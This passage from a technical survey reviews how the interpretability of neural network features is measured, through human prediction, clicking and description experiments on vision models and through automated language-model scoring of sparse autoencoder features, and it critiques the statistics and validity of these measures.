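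In the standard version, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate a feature map, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the middle. One strongly activates the feature map, and the other is from the low end of its activation range. The participant picks the one they think activates it strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

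Borowski and colleagues compared synthetic reference images, made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, to ordinary photographs from a dataset, which they included as a simple baseline to beat. The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, they were correct close to 50% of the time, so they could not reliably tell the answer from the query photographs alone.

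In a second experiment, 23 participants again scored higher with photographs than with synthetic pictures, and the gap widened to 91% against 72%. Scores with photographs barely changed between the experiments, but scores with synthetic pictures fell by ten points, so the size of the synthetic pictures' benefit is less certain. When shown only one strongly activating reference image, participants scored 73% if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was synthetic. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than laypeople. Feature maps that researchers had picked out as especially interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

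Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. This is reasonable for ordinary features but less so for trojans. If none of the analyst's photographs contain the trigger, a synthetic picture may be the only kind that conveys anything about it.

The experiment also tried to measure the best performance people could achieve. The queries came from the extremes of each feature map's range, where the right answer should be most obvious, so 92% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of understanding. Borowski and colleagues admit that participants often surprised them by finding the correct image, and that they could not explain how participants had done it.

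### Larger networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare networks. One might expect scale to make networks easier to understand, because a network with more neurons has less need to store several features in the same neuron, and networks trained on more images make decisions more like people's.

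They tested nine image networks, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some of the networks were trained on about one million labelled images and others on 400 million captioned images. They drew 84 units (feature maps or their equivalents) at random from each network. Paid online workers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks, and 30 people judged each unit.

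With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% on every network. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks were not easier to understand. With synthetic references, participants' scores tended to fall as network accuracy rose. Participants scored no higher on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues chose enough units to detect differences of about ten percentage points between two networks, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a large benefit of scale than against a small one.

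The researchers then repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly harder queries, replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations and the corresponding point at the low end. The reference images still showed the extremes. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures. At the 95th and 85th percentiles, scores fell further. The units that people had understood best in the easy version were not reliably the best understood in the harder ones.

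This result limits what can be concluded from the 80% figure. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations of 15 units and found a single smooth distribution, without a separate peak at the top, so there is no sign that the harder photographs trigger different behaviour in the units. Participants could recognise the most extreme examples of a feature but had little idea of what moderately activates it. An analyst who wants to predict when a network will misbehave needs to know both.

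Units within one network differed much more than the network averages did, but nobody has found a simple property that predicts which units people will understand. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how sparsely a unit activates and how sharply its activation stands out from its surroundings in the image, and neither predicted this. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the usual metrics for sparse autoencoder features correlate neither with one another nor with an automated score that they had checked in a user study. Testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet with people would cost about $25,000, so in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) looked for an automated substitute for human testing.

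### Scores without useful examples

A participant may choose the right photograph by elimination, without knowing what the feature responds to. If the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the queries shows corn, the other query is probably the answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how much elimination contributes to correct choices in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

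The researchers used two networks from the 2023 comparison, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them like the tokens of a text. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images provide almost no information about the feature. If the test measured only knowledge of what activates a feature, participants' accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

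These participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials), both significantly above chance. People without any references scored near chance in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, so the extra information probably came from the weakly activating references.

The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, more than the three points that separated the published scores. Colin and colleagues therefore subtract each baseline from the published score, and the ranking reverses:

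| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the baseline, in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The last row shows that the reversal depends on the method of correction. Suppose that participants understand a unit in a share $k$ of trials and perform at the baseline $b$ in the rest. Their score is then $s = k + (1-k)b$, which gives

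$$k = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

For ResNet-50 this is $(0.83-0.60)/0.40 = 0.575$, and for ViT-B/32 it is $(0.80-0.536)/0.464 = 0.569$. This common correction for guessing in multiple-choice tests leaves the two networks practically tied. Even the subtracted gains differ by only 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about three points from the baselines alone, so the control experiment does not establish that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand. It shows that the raw scores cannot rank networks this close together, because participants earn some of each score by elimination, and the amount varies with the network.

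Elimination gives people partial knowledge of a feature by showing what the feature doesn't respond to. But it helps little with naming the feature or predicting where it will appear in an unfamiliar image.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants can't answer by elimination. In the clicking task, participants see a new image and click where they expect the feature to be active, which gives a score called localizability. In the description task, which measures what the paper calls semanticity, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

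The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of each network, with 3,840 dictionary directions for the smallest network and 7,680 for the others. To compare features with similar roles, Colin and colleagues used the same 559 photographs, from different categories, for every network. They discarded features that fired on more than 10% of image patches, then took the three remaining features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction for each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per network. Some features appeared more than once, so the number of different features ranged from 545 to 1,305 per network and totaled about 5,900.

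Participants in both tasks saw the same explanation of a feature: one synthetic picture, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active. RISE, the method that produced the heatmaps, covers random parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

Scoring a click requires some care because features differ in how much of the image they cover. Let $p$ be the percentile of the clicked pixel in the query image's own heatmap, so that $p = 0.85$ means the heatmap is at least as strong there as at 85% of its pixels. Let $p_\mu$ be the percentile of the heatmap's mean value. The score is

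$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the mean is at percentile 0.7, as it might be if a small bright region raises the average. A click at percentile 0.85, halfway between the mean and the maximum, scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.15/0.3 = 0.75$. A click at percentile 0.35, halfway between the minimum and the mean, scores $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.35/0.7 = 0.25$. A click on a pixel of average strength scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance.

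Random clicks score 0.40 on average when the mean is at percentile 0.7. In that case, 70% of clicks land below the mean and score 0.25 on average, while 30% land above it and score 0.75 on average, which gives $0.7 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.40$. In an earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues stated that random clicks average 0.5, but this holds only when the mean is at percentile 0.5. The more concentrated a feature is, the lower the average score from random clicks, so the scale slightly penalises concentrated features.

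A more worrying possibility is that participants ignore the explanation and click on the most prominent object. Many of the tested features probably lie on that object, since the researchers chose features that matter for classifying the photograph. Colin and colleagues do not report a version of the clicking task with uninformative examples, the control that exposed the weakness of the older test. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of a clicking score reflects general knowledge of where important things appear in photographs, or whether that amount is the same for every network.

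Descriptions have two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a participant's words and small crops from the nine photographs, each centred on the spot where the feature is most active. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, computes this similarity. Plausibility scores run only from about 0.13 to 0.35, and mismatched descriptions average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different participants' descriptions of the same feature, which a separate language model measures. The description task covered about 300 features per network, spread evenly across the range of clicking scores, and collected about 900 descriptions per network.

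### The six networks compared

Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 native English speakers online and kept the 377 who passed the practice and attention checks. These participants gave about 13,400 responses. All six networks are vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are all the same size.

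The table gives the median scores. The figures for classification accuracy and coarse similarity come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, an extended abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the same six networks. Coarse similarity is how often a network's choice of the odd one out among three objects matches people's choice; chance is 33%.

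| Network | Clicking score (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Coarse similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
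| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0 | 40.8 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on clicking, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised networks of the same size, but ViT-B was the only supervised network of that size in the study. The smaller ViT-S scored about the same as DINOv3 and CLIP on clicking. The selection of features may also have helped ViT-B, because it favoured features useful for assigning categories, which is what supervised networks learn to do.

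Participants were most confident with DINOv2, yet it came last of the six networks on clicking and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the networks, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). The differences in confidence, about 0.3 on a five-point scale, are too small to show that participants felt certain about DINOv2 and doubtful about the rest, but participants showed no sign of noticing how much worse they were doing with it. Hase and Bansal found a similar mismatch between students' ratings of explanations and their ability to predict a model's behavior, and these results extend that finding to features that people described in their own words.

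The paper reports scores for whole networks and does not give reliable scores for single features. In a pilot with 80 neurons of DINOv2, Colin and colleagues found that testing more neurons stabilised the network's average faster than testing each neuron more often. They therefore spread the clicking trials across many features, most of which received only one or two clicks. This design suits comparisons between networks, but an analyst who needs to know whether people understand a particular feature would need many more responses on it.

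### What six networks can show

Colin and colleagues' main conclusion, based on correlations across the six networks, is that capability and interpretability are independent. They compared the three interpretability scores with ImageNet accuracy, segmentation (labelling each part of an image) and perceptual grouping (deciding which patches belong to the same object). They also compared the scores with locality (how much a feature's activation concentrates in a small part of the image) and coarse similarity.

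| Compared with | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

None of the nine correlations between interpretability and task performance is statistically significant, but all six correlations of interpretability with locality and coarse similarity are. Colin and colleagues infer that task performance is a poor predictor of interpretability, while locality and coarse similarity do predict it.

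The first inference does not follow, because a correlation of −0.48 across six points has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.93 to 0.54. The data are compatible with both no relation and a strong tendency for more accurate networks to be harder to understand.

An exact permutation test shows how little six points can detect. It uses ranks instead of raw scores. If $d$ is the difference between a network's ranks on two measures, the rank correlation for $n$ networks without ties is

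$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Six ranks can occur in $6! = 720$ different orders. If two measures were unrelated, every way of matching their ranks would be equally likely, so the p-value is simply the share of the 720 orders that give a correlation at least as strong as the observed one, in either direction:

| Rank correlation, positive or negative | Orders at least as extreme | p-value |
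|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 0.943 | 12 | 0.017 |
| 0.886 | 24 | 0.033 |
| 0.829 | 42 | 0.058 |
| 0.771 | 74 | 0.103 |

With six networks, a rank correlation must reach 0.886 to be significant at the conventional 0.05 level, so two rankings could have a correlation of 0.829 and still count as "not significantly correlated".

The choice of correlation also changes the comparison between accuracy and coarse similarity. The paper labels its figures as Spearman correlations, which use ranks, but they match Pearson correlations, which use the raw scores. The extended abstract prints several of the same figures with the symbol for Pearson. Calculated from ranks, clicking has a correlation of 0.77 with coarse similarity (p = 0.10) and −0.75 with ImageNet accuracy (p = 0.11, allowing for the tie between ViT-S and CLIP). Neither correlation is statistically significant, and the order of the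 six networks gives almost as much evidence that accuracy goes with lower interpretability as that coarse similarity goes with higher interpretability.

The Pearson figures aren't wrong, since raw scores contain more information than ranks, but a conclusion that depends on the choice of coefficient is fragile. Some of the positive correlations may also be accidental, because the paper's main text reports 27 correlations with interpretability, and with that many tests one or two will often look significant by chance. Only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The six networks also aren't independent, since they include two versions of DINO, two supervised networks that differ mainly in size, and two networks trained on captions. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks give little statistical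 power and make it hard to separate properties that occur together.

Changing a network gives better evidence about causes than comparing six finished ones. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), three of the same researchers, tested a version of DINOv2 that others had trained further to match people's judgments of which images look alike. The further training made its features visibly more concentrated and easier to locate, with a clicking score of 86.8% compared with 71.2% for the original, but its ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 77% instead of 84%.

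The extra training used human similarity judgments about sets of three images, taken from the dataset used to measure fine-grained similarity in the comparison of six networks. In that comparison, a network's agreement with people on these judgments did not correlate significantly with its interpretability, and Colin and colleagues concluded that this agreement was not what matters. Yet training on the judgments produced one of the largest improvements in either paper. The training may have worked by making features more local, which would fit the strong correlation between locality and interpretability.

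Zimmermann and colleagues provide some evidence against locality. In their convolutional networks, units whose activation stood out more sharply from its surroundings were not easier to understand, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. They used a different measure and task, and they compared units within a network instead of averages across networks, so both results can be right. Colin and colleagues could use their existing data to check whether, within each network, the more local of its several hundred features get better clicks.

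The six networks do show that high capability does not guarantee understandable features, because DINOv2 had the highest ImageNet accuracy in the group and the lowest clicking score. The comparison of nine networks supports the same conclusion. Neither result rules out a tendency for more capable networks to have less understandable features.

### Heatmaps and CLIP as answer keys

The older test checked participants' answers against the activation itself, but the newer tasks rely on other tools to determine the correct answer. A click counts as correct if it lands where RISE locates the feature, and a description counts as plausible if CLIP matches it to the photographs. An error in either tool can therefore make participants seem to understand a feature better or worse than they do.

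Colin and colleagues checked the heatmaps by scoring the same clicks against HSIC, another method for locating what activates a feature:

| Network | Clicking score with RISE (%) | Clicking score with HSIC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |

ViT-B stays first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.714 (p = 0.111). Colin and colleagues describe the rankings as highly correlated, but elsewhere in the paper they treat a correlation of −0.77 (p = 0.072) between segmentation and plausibility as evidence that the two are unrelated. RISE and HSIC both alter parts of an image and measure the response, so they may share errors.

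The locality result also depends on the heatmaps. Locality is a property of the RISE heatmaps that participants study and that determine which clicks are correct, so a concentrated heatmap may simply be a clearer hint. This affects the correlation between locality and agreement least, because agreement only compares people's descriptions with one another. That correlation is also the weakest of the three, at 0.82.

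The plausibility scores were more robust. Colin and colleagues replaced the crops with whole photographs and tried six other networks in place of CLIP. The alternative scores for single descriptions had correlations of 0.70 to 0.91 with the originals. The two supervised networks ranked highest and SigLIP lowest with every scorer, even when SigLIP was the scorer. The order of the networks in between varied more. CLIP, which is both the standard scorer and one of the networks tested, ranked above the two DINO networks when it was the scorer but clearly below them when a network called BLIP was.

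Colin and colleagues also trained a second sparse autoencoder for each network from a different random start. Between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in the second autoencoder. When they counted only these features, no network's clicking score moved by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised networks stayed ahead of all four foundation models. The ranking therefore does not depend much on features that appear in only one training run.

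None of these checks shows whether a description is faithful to the feature. CLIP would give "dog" a good score for photographs of dogs on lawns even if the feature responded to grass. Colin and colleagues accept this limit because there is no dependable way to check a description against an internal feature in the networks they tested. Multiple-choice tests on planted trojans avoid the problem because the researchers chose the trigger and know the right answer.

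## Using models as judges in place of people

The estimated cost of testing GoogLeNet with people is about $3.60 per unit, and sparse autoencoders for language models can have far more features than GoogLeNet has units. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, worked with dictionaries of up to a million features. At the same price, testing the largest would cost about $3.6 million, and researchers comparing designs have to test many dictionaries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, point out that even tens of thousands of features are too many to describe by hand. Most researchers therefore use a model in place of human participants.

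### Describing a feature and predicting from the description

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reused human labels instead of running a new experiment for every unit. They took images in which people had already marked objects, parts, materials and colours, and measured how much the area where a unit was most active overlapped with the regions marked for each concept. The concept with the largest overlap became the unit's label, so the method can only find concepts that were marked in the images.

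Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the list with free-form descriptions. A language model reads texts that activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. A second model uses only the description to estimate how active the neuron will be on each token of other texts. The description's score depends on how well these estimates correlate with the real activations.

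Estimating every activation is expensive, so newer versions ask simpler questions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a common one:

1. They collect up to 15 texts that activate the feature most strongly.
2. A language model writes a short description of the feature from these texts.
3. They assemble 100 test texts. Fifty activate the feature at varying strengths, and fifty are random texts that do not activate it.
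4. Another copy of the language model reads the description and predicts, for each test text, whether the feature is active.
5. The automated interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

This is forward simulation with a language model as the participant. A small example shows what the score can miss. Suppose that a feature's strongest examples are all weather forecasts, and the language model describes it as "mentions of snow". The test then uses ten texts instead of 100:

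| Test text | Feature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Snow will reach the coast by dawn | Active | Active |
| Expect ten centimetres of snow tonight | Active | Active |
| Rain turning to snow on high ground | Active | Active |
| Light snow is likely in the north | Active | Active |
| More snow on Friday, then clearer skies | Active | Active |
| The committee approved the budget | Inactive | Inactive |
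| Boil the pasta for nine minutes | Inactive | Inactive |
| The function returns an empty list | Inactive | Inactive |
| Her train was late again | Inactive | Inactive |
| Shares fell after the announcement | Inactive | Inactive |

All ten predictions are correct, so the score is 1.0. But suppose the feature responds only to forecasts. If someone collects ten new sentences about snow and only four are forecasts, the description will cover all ten, but the feature will respond to only those four and not to the other six, which include sentences about snowmen and ski holidays.

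The test does not reveal this because its inactive texts are random, and random texts rarely mention snow. Say that 10 in every 10,000 texts mention it and the feature is active on four of them. Of the 9,996 inactive texts, only six mention snow, so even a sample of 50 has just a 3% chance of including one. Write $A$ for "the feature is active" and $D$ for "the description fits the text". With equal numbers of active and inactive texts, the expected score is

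$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(D \mid A) + P(\text{not } D \mid \text{not } A)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 + \tfrac{9990}{9996}\Big] \approx 0.9997$$

while the share of matching texts that activate the feature is $P(A \mid D) = 4/10$. An analyst who uses the description to predict where the feature will appear needs the second number.

A description can also be too narrow. If a feature described as "mentions of snow" also responded weakly to sleet and hail, a test that used only the strongest examples would not reveal the omission. Sampling active texts at varying strengths, as Korznikov and colleagues do, helps detect descriptions that are too narrow but not ones that are too broad. Detecting those requires inactive texts that nearly fit the description. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model use the description to write texts that should activate the feature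 and similar texts that should not. They then score the description on both.

An understandable feature may also get a low score because the first model described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that the usual procedure mixes up the quality of the written description with the interpretability of the feature. Tian and colleagues looked at features that had low automated scores but responded reliably to similar texts, and most seemed easy to understand.

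### Features with gaps

In the snow example, a better description would solve the problem. Tian and colleagues wanted to know whether some features have gaps that no reasonable description would capture. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it, without any description, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

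Researchers sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They kept the 2,061 that fired often enough to study and still fired on shortened versions of their own examples. Most had high sensitivity, meaning they fired on most new texts similar to those examples. But of the 1,347 features with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. They tested each feature on ten texts, so some of the 82 may have done this badly by chance. A feature that truly fires on 80% of similar texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

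Tian and colleagues ran a blind check with human annotators, at least one of whom was an author, to test whether the new texts were poor imitations. The annotators rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that had activated it. The check was small, but it suggests that the failures came from gaps in the features rather than from poor imitations.

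Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in seven other sets of autoencoders, each with a different design. One known cause is that the sparsity penalty is lower when a general feature doesn't fire on inputs that a more specific feature covers. A "maths" feature may not fire on algebra because the dictionary also has an "algebra" feature. The apostrophe direction in Pythia-70M, which doesn't fire on "we'll" and "don't", where other directions fire instead, looks like a small case of this. The consequences would be worse for someone who monitors a "harmful requests" feature and assumes that it fires on all of them.

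### Similar images and labelled concepts

For image networks, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) kept the choice between two photographs from the human experiments but replaced the participant with a measure of how similar two images look to people. The measure compares each of the two new photographs with the strongly and the weakly activating references. A unit scores well if the photograph that activates it is clearly more similar to the strongly activating references than the other photograph is. The scores correlated well with earlier human results, and the method was practical to apply to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. The human comparisons, of six and nine networks, were too small to establish this relation.

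However, the similarity measure also uses the weakly activating references, so a feature may score well because the answer can be found by elimination, as in the human test. The measure may also miss features that people recognise by reasoning about a scene, because the images that activate such a feature need not look alike.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, returned to the approach of *Network Dissection* and added an experiment. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 for two collections of photographs. In one, people had labelled birds with attributes such as colour and pattern, and in the other they had labelled everyday objects. For each label, Klotz and colleagues looked for the features whose activity matched it best. The match combines precision $P$, the share of activating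 images that have the label, with recall $R$, the share of labelled images that activate the feature:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They also allowed combinations of up to three features, counting the concept as present if any of them fired, because a dictionary may split one concept among several features. They subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because larger dictionaries produce more good matches by chance.

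A feature that responds to leaves could still match "spotted breast" because spotted birds often sit in front of leaves. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, or remove one kind of object from a scene, while keeping everything else the same. They discarded faulty edits by hand. Features matched to something added should switch on, and those matched to something removed should switch off. The score is $\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$, where the two terms are the average changes in activation across image pairs for additions and removals. It was near zero for untrained autoencoders, whereas one popular metric barely distinguished trained from untrained ones.

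The two tests sometimes gave different results as dictionary size increased. For one type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's representations of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, three of the four types responded less well to edits at the largest sizes, even though their matching scores held steady or kept improving. Klotz and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries can be less interpretable and recommend moderate sizes.

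That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. A large dictionary may split "spotted breast" into many narrower features, each easy to understand, and a combination of three would then miss some edited images. No participants looked at the features, either. The human labels show that people recognise the concepts, but a feature that people would understand gets no credit if nobody labelled its concept. Unlike the describe-and-predict score, the edits provide evidence that the concept itself activates the feature, rather than something that usually accompanies the concept.

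### High scores from random networks

Heap and colleagues checked whether automated scores depend on what a network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They kept the learned input vector for each token in some copies and randomised it in others. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

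For each autoencoder, 100 features were scored with a method called fuzzing. A language model reads a feature's description and several texts with marked tokens, and must identify the texts whose marks show where the feature is active. The score is the probability that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

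The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's activation is spread over tokens by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the total activation that falls on token $i$. The entropy is zero if the feature fires on a single token. In the trained models it rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there become more abstract. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

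Much of the result arises because even a random network turns the same word into the same vector at the input, and an autoencoder can recover a feature that fires on that word. "Fires on the word 'snow'" is a correct description, and any reader would understand it. The high scores may therefore be right about human interpretability, but they aren't evidence that training created the feature or that the network uses it. According to the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring pipeline. Heap and colleagues also cite an experiment in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones.

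Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions used for reconstruction. In one version, they set the initial decoder directions at random and kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above. This version's average automated score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. They take this as a sign that current metrics are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

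The comparison is weaker than it sounds. A direction with similarity 0.8 to its starting point can still have similarity $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point, so training had considerable room to improve the directions. More importantly, the automated score depends only on when a feature is active, and the encoder, which determines this, was trained freely. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The score therefore falls when the activation patterns are random, though a striking number of random patterns still allow a passable description.

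### Agreement with human raters

Two papers from 2026 compared language models with human raters directly. In *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and human annotators read activating texts for 100 features and rated how clear a pattern the texts formed, from 1 to 5. The ratings were identical for 91 features, one point apart for seven and two points apart for two. The paper does not state how many annotators there were or what they knew about the subject. It also does not correct for chance agreement, which may be high because the average ratings reported for four types of autoencoder lie between 4.15 and 4.44, and two raters who give mostly fours and fives will often agree by chance.

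Liu and colleagues had two researchers with experience in interpreting sparse autoencoders rate explanations of 40 features, without seeing the model's scores or each other's. They rated how well each explanation linked the texts that activate a feature to the words it makes more likely. The model's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two raters' scores, which had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. On whether an explanation was good enough to pass, the model's verdicts matched one rater's on 38 of the 40 features and the other's on 37. With so few features, a match on 38 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 83% to 99%. Liu and colleagues also chose features with low, middle and high scores, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain than in a random sample.

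Neither paper tested the describe-and-predict score. Both show that a language model can reproduce the ratings people give when they read the same evidence. Those ratings measure plausibility, and ratings like these did not predict the gains in Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, so a model that copies them perfectly might still be a poor guide to how well people would do at prediction. A stronger validation would give people and language models the same descriptions and test texts, and compare which features each predicts correctly. It should include laypeople, because two specialists may see patterns that most analysts would miss.

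### Are interpretable autoencoders better for steering?

To steer a language model, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. If the feature represents cake, the text should start to mention cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with higher automated scores are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated the steered texts from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether the concept appeared, whether the text followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

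Wang and colleagues compared the autoencoders in pairs. If $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more interpretable one also steers better, and $D$ the number in which it steers worse, Kendall's rank correlation without ties is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54. It was slightly negative in the two least sparse groups, but not significantly so.

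Many features hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This at least doubled the average steering score for all three language models, raising it from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma 2 2B. The correlation with interpretability was now −0.069, with an interval that includes zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and utility disappears among the features that steer best.

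But the second correlation uses a different measure. It relates interpretability to each autoencoder's percentage gain from selection, not to its steering score after selection. If $g$ is the gain as a fraction, then

$$\text{score after selection} = \text{score before selection} \times (1 + g)$$

If the gain from selection, $g$, is unrelated to interpretability, the more interpretable autoencoders, which tended to score higher before selection, will tend to score higher afterward too. The result therefore means that interpretability does not predict which autoencoders benefit most from selection. Wang and colleagues would need to correlate interpretability with the final scores to find out whether the original relation survived.

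The relation may be weak partly because the automated score concerns what activates a feature, whereas steering depends on what the feature promotes. Liu and colleagues compared the two for 215 features and found that they differed in 70.7% of cases. One feature responded to the topic of tourism but, when amplified, promoted particular destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, so an analyst who read "tourism" and expected general talk of travel would be wrong about its effect. The 70.7% figure is inexact because a language model made the classifications, which the authors then reviewed, and the two human raters agreed on only 70% of such labels.

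### What an automated score can stand in for

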